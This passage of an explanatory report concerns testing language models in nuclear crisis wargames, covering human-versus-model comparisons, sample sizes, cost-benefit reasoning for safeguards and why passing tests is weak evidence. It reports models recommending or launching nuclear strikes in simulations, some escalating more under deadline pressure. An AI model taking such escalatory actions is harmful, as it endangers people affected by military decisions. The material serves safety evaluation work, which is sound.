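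| A pressure changes both by about the same amount | AI games may be a fair guide to that pressure's effect, even if their rates are wrong |
| A pressure changes the models more than people | Models may be reacting to a cue about the expected answer |
| A pressure changes neither | Leaving it out did little harm in this crisis |

Changes in the rate of strike requests are more useful than the rate itself. If the ally cut that rate by 15 percentage points among both human players and models, the model results would be right about the ally's effect even if the models' rate was far too high.

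The human side would require many participants. If a pressure cut nuclear use from 40% of teams to 20%, researchers would need about 80 teams per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. Four conditions would require 320 teams, or about 1,600 people in teams of five. The International Crisis Wargame recruited 115 teams in two years, and splitting that many among four conditions would reliably reveal only very large effects. It would be more realistic to start with two conditions, the plain version and the one where an ally has a veto, since an ally can both restrain a leader and make an attack more tempting.

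Nothing in this design makes anyone afraid for their life, so if people proved much more restrained than models, critics couldn't attribute the gap to danger. The gap would have to come from something that influences people even when they are safe, such as moral conviction, habit or concern for their reputation.

### Why one bad outcome can justify precaution

A government doesn't need to know how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to take precautions against it. A single clear case shows that the model can do so under some conditions. If a safeguard costs *K*, the disaster would cost *L*, and the safeguard reduces the probability of disaster by *d*, then it is worth having when

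*dL* > *K*.

If the disaster would be a million times as bad as the safeguard's drawbacks, the safeguard is justified when it lowers the probability of disaster by more than one in a million. This holds whether the model's true rate of recommending a strike is 95% or 1%.

Rivera, Schneider and colleagues reasoned similarly, although nuclear use was much rarer in their results. In a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), they advised policymakers to be cautious about proposals to use language models in military and foreign policy decisions. They also reported that the most escalatory and unpredictable of their five models was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). One model is weak evidence about the effects of RLHF, but it is a reason for a ministry to find out how a developer trained a model before using it.

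People have also used nuclear weapons in wargames, including SIGNAL and Proud Prophet, so a single bad outcome with an AI model can't show that a human adviser would be safer. Precautions can also create risks. If a ministry banned a model from analysing warning data and its officers then missed a false alarm that the model would have caught, the ban would have made war more likely. Precautions are easiest to justify when they take little effort and don't interfere with useful work, such as requiring officers to draft their own options before they see a model's.

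Payne's deadline result suggests another easy safeguard. He argues that safety tests should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario and the opponent. A tester who had seen only GPT-5.2's six appearances without a deadline would have found one case of nuclear use and might have considered the model fairly safe.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a model that launches only occasionally can pass many runs by chance. In Touchent's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in the 30 English runs in which the two sides were level. A model that launched 10% of the time would have about a 4% chance of getting through 30 such runs without a launch (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with similar confidence, Touchent would have needed about 3,000 runs without a launch, and the result would hold only for that prompt.
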